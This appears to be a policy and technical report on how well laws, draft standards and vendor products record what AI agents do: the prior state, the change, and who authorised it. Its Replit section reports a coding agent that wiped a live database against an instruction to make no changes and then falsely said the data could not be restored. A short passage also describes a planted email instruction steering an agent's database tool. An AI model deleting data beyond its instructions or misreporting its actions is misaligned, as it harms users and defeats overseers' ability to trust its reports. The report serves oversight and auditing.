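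The European process may also become shorter. Normally a draft goes through a round of comments, called an enquiry, and then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the vote if the enquiry is positive. The committee would then address any comments in the next version. If prEN 18229-1 took this route and a reviewer pointed out a missing field, the first edition could be published without that field.

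#### ISO/IEC 24970

The 2025 draft, available in part through CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), defines auditability as the ability to collect and provide the evidence needed for an audit, which is close to Nian and colleagues' definition. The draft also allows logs to come from outside the AI system, such as from a monitoring tool, so a company could treat the supplier database's history as part of its AI logs.

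The draft says that a log entry can include a timestamp, a source identifier, an event code, a severity level and the data itself, known as the payload. Suppose the purchasing agent's entry contained these values:

- **Timestamp:** 10:04:40
- **Source:** purchasing-07
- **Event:** row updated
- **Severity:** routine
- **Payload:** the new address and new account number

The entry has all five components but lacks the old account number, the employee's request and an approver's name. The five components alone therefore don't make an entry auditable, although the payload could hold all three missing items and the draft has a separate clause on what to log.

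Companies have to choose which events to log according to risk. They also have to explain their choice in the system's technical documentation, along with the accuracy of the timestamps, the structure of the log and what happens if its memory fills up. If the approver field were missing, an auditor could use this documentation to see whether the company had decided to leave it out or the logger had failed.

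#### prEN 18229-1

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which is mainly for providers, defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that doesn't happen. A second approval that never arrived could therefore count as an event. That would help with the problem in Nian and colleagues' framework, where an auditor can't tell an approval that was never given from one that was given but not recorded.

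Other definitions are less helpful for auditing a single action. For the purposes of Article 12, traceability means that an authority or the provider can use the logs to check whether the system was operating as the version placed on the market and whether it stayed within its intended purpose. The purchasing agent could pass both checks while writing version 19, because the company bought it to edit supplier rows. The logs could therefore meet this definition without showing whether anyone had approved the new account.

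The definition of harm has a similar effect. It covers injury to health and interference with fundamental rights, but damage to property only when it could lead to one of the other two. Discrimination by a hiring agent would count, but a supplier payment sent to a fraudster usually wouldn't. A company that voluntarily used the standard for its purchasing agent should therefore add financial loss to the harms it considers when choosing what to log.

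The draft is stricter than the Act's six-month minimum when a harm would be irreversible. The provider then has to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and establish its cause.

The draft also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which hash chains and signatures alone can't establish.

### What has NIST proposed in the United States?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far addressed agent records by asking questions. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. NIST published it in February 2026 and accepted comments until 2 April.

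Two of the paper's questions concern audits: how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation so that nobody can later deny them. The paper doesn't answer either question or set any required fields.

Its planned areas of work cover much of what an auditor needs. They include linking each user to the agents that act for them, and recording the agents' actions, the data they generate and the outcomes. They also include tracking where prompts and other inputs came from, which could help an auditor trace the new account number to an email. They don't include saving the old value of a changed record.

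The project would start with agents inside organisations, where the owner can control both the agent and the systems it uses, and leave outside agents from untrusted sources until later. NIST intends to produce a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. The guide could show the purchasing company how to connect its tokens and logs, but it wouldn't create a legal duty to keep them.

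### An auditing architecture for agents on the internet

The most complete proposal for linking these records is an Internet-Draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026). It opens with the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. To claim a refund, the user has to show which of the three agents was at fault.

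They propose four types of record:

- **Interaction records** contain prompts, replies, approvals and refusals. The employee's request for a new address would go here.
- **Action records** describe an agent's calls to tools and services, at the point where each call takes effect.
- **Delegation records** show who passed authority to whom, with what permissions and limits.
- **Authorisation transition records** show each change in an agent's permissions, including approvals, expiry and revocation.

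A trace identifier links all the records of one task, even if different organisations hold them. Each record also points to the event that came before it. In simplified form, a constructed action record for version 19 would be:

```
{
  "event_id": "act-19",
  "trace_id": "task-5120",
  "parent_id": "message-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-07-28T09:04:40Z",
  "actor": "purchasing-07",
  "on_behalf_of": "employee-4821",
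  "action": {
    "target": "suppliers.buyer.example",
    "operation": "update_row"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["employee-4821", "purchasing-07"],
  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["supplier.write"],
    "expires_at": "2026-07-28T09:05:00Z"
  }
}
```

An auditor could follow "parent_id" back to the employee's message and see that it mentioned only the address. This makes the record much better evidence of authority than "row updated", but hardly better evidence of what changed, because "update_row" doesn't show that the agent replaced the account number.

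The authorisation transition record is more complete. Kühlewind and Birkholz's example contains the old and new permissions, so an auditor can reconstruct what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. A similar pair of fields in the action record would show the old and new account numbers. Their field names are only placeholders, so a later version could add this pair. For privacy reasons, they prefer to record a hash of a tool's output instead of the output itself, so someone would have to store the output elsewhere.

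The architecture also specifies who writes each record. The service that receives a call records the request it saw, regardless of what the agent reports. An independent auditing service then signs important records and registers them in a transparency log. Agents may instead keep their own records and exchange them, which is simpler but requires more trust in whoever runs the agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that none of this helps if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the parties collude.

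Internet-Drafts aren't binding, so a company has to follow one only if a contract or a law requires it to. Anyone can submit a draft, it expires after at most six months, and its authors can replace or abandon it at any time. This draft is an individual submission that its authors label as work in progress, and it expires in March 2027. The agent identity draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which covers how tokens identify an agent and its user, isn't binding either.

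Existing financial law may matter more to the purchasing company. Kühlewind and Birkholz point to the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers company accounts and internal controls, and the EU's second payment services directive. They say such laws require transactions to be attributable, authorised and auditable. These laws may apply to a payment whether a clerk or an AI agent makes it.

### How the documents compare

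| Document | Prior state | Change | Authority | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12, general rule | Only if relevant to one of the three purposes | Same | Same | None of the three is required by name |
| AI Act, Article 12, remote biometric identification | The reference database | Inputs that led to a match | People who verified the results | The change, because a match isn't a record of what anyone did next |
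| ISO/IEC 24970, 2025 draft, general description of an entry | The payload could hold it | The payload could hold it | A source identifier | Authority, because the source may be only a piece of software |
| prEN 18229-1, definitions and purposes | Not specified | Events include changes to data the system processes | Not specified, except for people who review biometric results | Authority and old values |
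| Booth and colleagues | Sources of prompts and data | Actions and outcomes | Links between users and agents | The old value of changed data |
| Tokens in Kasselman and colleagues' draft | None | None | The agent, its user and its permissions | Prior state and change |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz, example records | Earlier permissions, but not earlier data | The operation, but not the values | The request, delegation chain and permissions | The old and new values |

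The laws and standards most often omit the old value. The documents on identity are the strongest on authority because they come from work on access control. The European documents are instead meant for finding out whether a product is safe and working as intended. None of these documents would guarantee that an auditor could compare versions 18 and 19 and match the difference to an approval.

### Should the law list the fields?

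General wording has advantages. Article 12 applies to software that diagnoses disease and to software that ranks job applicants, and a single list of fields would fit both badly. General wording also remains applicable as technology changes. A list written for systems that only make predictions might have required the input, the output and a confidence score. It would have needed amending to cover tool calls and delegation chains, which the word "events" already covers.

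Companies also learn from experience what they need to log. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 says that developers can't fully know what is important until a system is running, and prEN 18229-1 has a section on continually reassessing which events to log. A fixed list in a law could discourage this reassessment if companies treated the list as the most they had to do.

A company may comply with logging requirements and still be unable to answer an auditor. Suppose its hiring agent logs every application, score and error, and the company keeps the logs for a year. A rejected applicant complains, and the company replies that a recruiter reviewed the agent's decision. If the log has no field for the reviewer, nobody can check this claim. The company could still reasonably say that it had recorded events relevant to risk and monitoring.

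*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* takes a stricter view, arguing that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which such logs don't show. This reading is plausible because Article 12 requires logs that help deployers monitor the system, but a regulator or court might not agree.

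The Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to competent people with the necessary authority. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, companies often try to prove this with an organisation chart. A chart might show that a recruitment manager was responsible for the agent, but it can't show that the manager looked at a particular application. The association recommends evidence that names the reviewer and states what they could decide, when they had to intervene and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

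It seems best to keep the law general and put a short list of minimum fields in the standards, which committees can revise more easily. For any action that changes a record, sends a message or makes a payment, the list could require the old value where there is one, the new value or content, the request behind the action, and the approver or an explicit "none". Companies could still decide which other events to record according to risk. The list would have to let records refer to data stored elsewhere, since some of these values will be personal or confidential.

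## What do AI companies and agent products record today, and how long do they keep it?

The draft standards aren't binding, so an auditor today mostly has to rely on what the agent's vendor logs. Anthropic and OpenAI both let business customers retrieve records of what their agents did. A vendor usually records much more about an agent that runs inside its own app than about one that a customer builds using its programming interface, or API.

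Anthropic's customers can turn on an activity feed, which lists who did what and when. A sample entry in the *Compliance API* shows that a user started a chat and gives the user's ID, email address and network address. The feed leaves out the text of prompts and replies, according to the *Compliance API FAQ*. That text is in separate session transcripts, which cover products such as Claude Code and Cowork, an agent for general office work.

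OpenAI offers similar records for "workspace agents", which teams build and share inside ChatGPT. Its *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists log entries for the start and end of each run, the agent's messages, its requests to connected apps, and anything it reads from or writes to its memory.

### Which of the three facts do these logs cover?

**Prior state.** If the purchasing agent ran in Cowork, the transcript would include the results of its tool calls, so an auditor could see version 17 of the supplier row. By default, Anthropic cuts each text result to 10,000 bytes, though a customer can request up to about 1 MiB. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, transcripts also leave out the system prompt, the tool definitions and the model's thinking, so an auditor couldn't tell from them what standing instructions the agent had. OpenAI is better here because it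 lets customers export the full configuration of every workspace agent and a log of every change to it. Neither vendor's log would contain version 18, which the agent never read.

**Change.** Both vendors log the agent's calls to outside services, which should include the new account number. Anthropic warns that transcripts of sessions on a user's computer cover only Claude's instructions and output, not anything else that happened on the machine. According to Elastic, which makes log-search software, the log for OpenAI's connected apps contains the agent's request and any results the app sent back. The old account number would still have to come from the database.

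**Authority.** Anthropic's transcripts identify the signed-in user. When Cowork runs a scheduled task in the cloud, the record identifies both the agent and the person who started it. By default, OpenAI's workspace agents need a person's approval before they change anything, but the agent's builder can change this setting.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can export each approval decision, but a person may not have made it. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second agent that approves low-risk actions, and some high-risk ones if the user has given enough authority. An auditor would therefore need to know whether an employee or another model approved the action.

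When people use a workspace agent in the chat program Slack, the agent generally reaches other services through one shared connection, because Slack can't pause the run while each person signs in. If the purchasing agent worked this way, the supplier database would record the shared connection as the writer of version 19, and the auditor would have to find the employee's name in another log.

| Fact | Anthropic's transcripts | OpenAI's workspace agents | What the company would have to add |
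|---|---|---|---|
| Prior state | What the agent read, but not its standing instructions | The agent's configuration and its history of changes | Version 18 of the row |
| Change | Tool calls and their results | Requests to connected apps and their results | The old account number, and proof that the write took effect |
| Authority | The signed-in user | The user in many entries; approval required by default | The limits of the request, and finance's approval |

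### Sessions that leave no transcript

Whether the same agent leaves a transcript can depend on how the employee signed in. Anthropic doesn't provide transcripts of Claude Code sessions that use an API key, go through another company's cloud service or run in Anthropic's own cloud. If the purchasing company had built its agent directly on Anthropic's API, the activity feed would contain administrative events but no prompts or replies, so the company's own harness would have to log those.

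Recording also starts only when the customer turns it on, and nobody can recover earlier activity. A dishonest administrator could turn the feed off. Anthropic would still record that change, but not most later events.

Customers also have to check that their exports are complete. Anthropic's system returns neither a total count nor a checksum. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* therefore advises customers to note where each export started and ended and how many records it contained, and to store a hash of each record. Those hashes would reveal later edits to the customer's copy, but not whether Anthropic's copy was complete.

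OpenAI delivers its logs as files that it describes as immutable, each covering about ten minutes. On that description alone, they would reach level 1 of Nian and colleagues' four-level integrity scale. OpenAI may deliver the same event twice, so each event has an identifier that the customer can use to remove duplicates.

### How long do the vendors keep the records?

Retention periods vary a great deal, even within one company. Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets out different rules for its apps and its API, and OpenAI has a separate rule for almost every feature of its API.

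| Vendor | Record | Default period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Activity feed | 6 years |
| Anthropic | Transcripts of sessions on users' computers | 6 years, unless the customer sets another period |
| Anthropic | Transcripts of sessions in the cloud | No default period |
| Anthropic | Prompts and replies sent through the API | Not kept, except for 30 days with the newest models |
| Anthropic | Transcripts of agents that Anthropic hosts for developers | Until the customer deletes them |
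| OpenAI | Compliance log files | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI | API logs kept to detect misuse | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI | Saved state of agents built on the API | Until the customer deletes it |

OpenAI keeps compliance logs for only 30 days. In the supplier case, the supplier might not complain about a missing payment for six weeks, and by then the log of the write would be gone unless the purchasing company had exported it. A company that had to meet the AI Act's six-month minimum couldn't rely on these logs either. OpenAI's audit logs of administrative changes on its API have no fixed expiry date, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee they will remain available.

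Six years is long enough for most disputes, but customers can shorten it to as little as 30 days, according to Anthropic. If a company shortens the period, older transcripts disappear from its exports immediately, and lengthening it again doesn't restore those that have expired. Transcripts of cloud sessions are even less certain to be kept, because a user may be able to delete them.

Google and Microsoft also sell agents as part of larger cloud services, whose general logs cover some of what the agents do. In 2025, Google Cloud kept records of administrators' changes for 400 days. Records of who had read or written data were off by default for most services. If a customer turned them on, Google kept them for 30 days unless the customer chose a longer period. Under its standard plan, Microsoft kept audit entries about its Copilot assistant for 180 days. The entries identified the user, the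 time and the files Copilot had consulted, but Microsoft stored the text of the conversation separately. An auditor with only the entries could see that Copilot had opened an invoice, but not what the user had asked it to do.

### What does zero retention remove?

Anthropic and OpenAI offer some customers "zero data retention", under which the vendor doesn't store prompts or replies after answering. This protects confidential data but also removes a copy that the customer can't edit. Dai and colleagues used such copies to check their independent record of what passed between the harness and the model. A company that chooses zero retention should therefore have someone other than the agent's operators keep an equivalent record.

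Zero retention has many exceptions. Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it. Its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, normally require 30 days' retention. OpenAI may store data from ineligible features, such as agents built on its API, even when the customer has zero retention turned on. Customers should check that each feature their agent uses is eligible, because Anthropic doesn't normally block the ineligible ones.

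Both vendors also have newer arrangements that put data needed for safety checks in storage the customer controls. These could help an auditor if the customer keeps the data long enough, but the auditor would have to trust the customer not to alter it.

### OpenTelemetry, a common format for traces

A company that uses agents from several vendors may want all their records in one place. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for this, which engineers have long used to follow a request through many pieces of software. It divides a task into "spans", each covering one operation, with a start time, an end time and the identifier of the operation that called it. In simplified form, the purchasing agent's trace might be:

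```
span a1   run purchasing agent
span b1   query the model          parent: a1
span b2   open email               parent: a1
span b3   update supplier row      parent: a1
```

An auditor can see from the parent identifiers that all three operations belonged to one run, but not whether the account number in b3 came from the email in b2. A parent identifier records only which operation called which. A developer could add a link between the two spans, but the harness would need a record of where the account number came from.

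Records in the common format can also lack useful fields. Codex can export user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network connections. Cowork exports only summaries of tool inputs and details such as the size of each result and whether the call succeeded. Claude Code can include the contents of results if an administrator turns this on. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a test version of this export for its own agents. A company could load all of these records into one system and still have an approver's name for only some of the actions.

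OpenTelemetry is useful for audits because the vendor's software sends events as they happen and the customer decides how long to keep them. For Cowork, Anthropic sends nothing until an administrator provides a destination. Anthropic says Claude Code ignores export settings in a project's own files, so an attacker can't redirect the records by planting a settings file in a project the agent opens.

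### What has Microsoft's toolkit shipped?

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of open-source controls for agents, has a format for recording provenance. The *Data Provenance Model for AI Agents* describes a record for each piece of data an agent receives. The record contains the source, a hash of the content, any transformation, the policy decision, and how long to keep the record. It also states whether the data is confidential and whether it contains personal information.

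Much of this was still a plan in June 2026:

| Component | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Format of the provenance record | Defined |
| Provenance entries in the audit log | Shipped |
| Tracking of how sensitive a session's data is | Shipped |
| Policy checks on what tools return | Shipped |
| Links from each provenance record to its parent | Planned |
| A programming interface for creating the records | Planned |
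| Automatic detection of personal data | Planned |

The missing links matter most, because an auditor would again have to guess whether data from the email ended up in the supplier row.

The sensitivity tracking already works across a session. If a tool returns confidential data, the session's sensitivity level goes up and can't come down, so a rule could later stop the agent from emailing anything outside the company. This helps prevent leaks, but it doesn't show which data the agent put in a particular message.

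Even the finished format would leave gaps. Microsoft's example describes data that an agent read and has no fields for the old and new values of data it changed. It identifies the agent and the rule that allowed the read, but not the person behind the request or anyone who approved it. Microsoft presents the format as a way to comply with Article 10 of the AI Act, but that article mainly concerns the data used to train and test a system, and the logging duties are in Article 12.

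### What does the scan of open-source agents tell an auditor?

Open-source projects are easier to examine because anyone can read their code. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six well-known projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner, Agent Audit, searched the code for patterns that often lead to security faults, without running the agents. It reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them (44%) critical.

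In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. If the purchasing agent's database tool failed to check its input, an instruction planted in an email might lead the model to send a command that changed every supplier's row.

These findings are only indirect evidence about auditability, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that a system that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is reasonable, since an attacker who can run commands through a tool may also be able to edit the log. But a project's security doesn't determine how much it records, and one with dozens of unsafe tools could still log every call in full. The program placed only 134 of the findings in its highest confidence tier, so some of the others may be false alarms. Dai and colleagues' survey of 16 frameworks is better evidence because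 they looked for the records themselves.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined a broader set of 63 research papers, manuals and other public documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what an agent did, but only two clearly showed a way to recover from a bad action, and only one a way for someone to challenge an action. The sample favoured documents with plenty of technical detail, so typical ones may reveal even less. It also excludes anything companies have built but not described publicly.

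### Replit's deleted database

A widely reported accident in July 2025 shows what incomplete records can establish. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it then ran a command that wiped the project's live database.

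Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent admitted running the command without permission and said the lost records covered about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent also told Lemkin that the database couldn't be restored, but he recovered the data with Replit's rollback feature. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

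The evidence for the three facts was uneven:

- **Prior state:** The rollback recovered the earlier data, which made this the best-supported of the three. It depended on a copy that Replit's system had made before the accident.
- **Change:** The missing data showed that something had wiped the database. But the public account of which command did it, and of how many records were lost, came largely from the agent. A database log of the command would have been much stronger evidence.
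- **Authority:** The conversation contained Lemkin's instruction to stop making changes and no later permission. That is good evidence that the agent went beyond its instructions, although its credentials evidently allowed the deletion.

Replit may have had fuller logs than the public saw. On the public evidence, the agent's false statement about the rollback is a good reason to check its other statements, including its admission.

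### Personal data and secrets in the log

A log complete enough to settle such a case will also contain private information. Anthropic returns prompts, tool calls and results without masking passwords or personal data. A transcript of the purchasing agent's work could contain bank details, the clerk's phone number and every email the agent opened, so a thief might learn more from it than from the supplier database.

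The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, such as when a company no longer needs it. A company can refuse if another law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for a legal claim. Requests are harder to decide once the company is no longer legally required to keep the data. For example, a former contact at a supplier may ask for erasure, while the company wants to keep the log containing their data in case a dispute arises.

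Exported copies make the conflict worse. Anthropic advises customers to export content they may need later, because deletion through its Compliance API is immediate and permanent. A customer that does this has to find and erase the exported copy too.

#### Redaction that keeps a fingerprint

The company could replace each account number in the log with its hash. An auditor who later obtained the real number from the bank could hash it and check that the result matched the log. The auditor could also tell that the account had changed between versions 18 and 19, because the two hashes would differ.

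An ordinary hash gives poor protection to short values. If account numbers have eight digits, there are only 100 million possibilities. A modern graphics card can calculate more than a billion hashes a second, so trying them all would take at most

$$\frac{10^8}{10^9} = 0.1 \text{ seconds}$$

The company can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each hash. Outsiders then can't test their guesses, but anyone with the key still can, and if the company loses the key, auditors can't check any of the values. The same number always produces the same hash under one key, which could help an auditor notice that two suppliers share a bank account but would reveal the connection to everyone else who can read the log.

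Redaction works only on data that the software recognises. A program might reliably find account numbers but miss a sentence about an employee's illness. Secrets can also appear in error messages. Anthropic warns that an error message can repeat part of the request that caused it, and suggests that customers filter their telemetry if this concerns them.

#### Deletion by destroying the key

Another method is to encrypt each person's data in the log with a separate key and compute the hash chain from the encrypted text. To erase someone's data, the company destroys that person's key. The encrypted text stays in the log, so the chain stays valid. Copies in backups also become unreadable, as long as the backups contain neither the unencrypted data nor the key.

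Anthropic lets customers manage their own encryption keys. If a customer disables its key, Anthropic can no longer return the transcripts of sessions on users' computers, but it still lists the sessions and their times. The customer can enable the key again, so disabling it doesn't erase the transcripts. Metadata such as users' names and session times needs separate treatment because it is personal data too.

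This method fails if a readable copy exists anywhere else, such as in a search tool or an auditor's spreadsheet. It is also complicated when one email mentions five people, because the company has to encrypt parts of the text with different keys or erase more than the person requesting erasure asked for. And the dishonest employee who arranged the new bank account could destroy the evidence by destroying a single key, so the company should require two people to approve the destruction of a key, and log who they were and why they approved it.

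#### Separate views of one record

Most readers need only part of the record. Shi and DiFranzo recommend a different view for each group, with the same action identifier in all of them. For version 19, the views might be:

| Reader | What the view contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The employee who made the request | The new address, the changed bank account, and how to reverse the change | The agent's full prompt |
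| The agent's developers | The tool calls, errors and timing, with the account numbers masked | Bank details and unrelated emails |
| The auditor | The old and new values, the rule in force, the request and any approval | Little that bears on the change |
| The supplier | The change to its own details, who is responsible and how to correct it | Other suppliers' data |

The weakness is that whoever designs a view decides what its reader can discover. If the employee saw only "supplier details updated", they would have no reason to ask about the bank account. Masked numbers could also stop a developer from noticing that the agent had copied the account from the wrong supplier.

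Separate views also don't reduce the amount of data the company holds. An administrator can usually still read the full record, so the company should log who opens it. Anthropic's activity feed does this for requests made through the Compliance API, and it has another type of entry for when Anthropic employees look at a customer's data.
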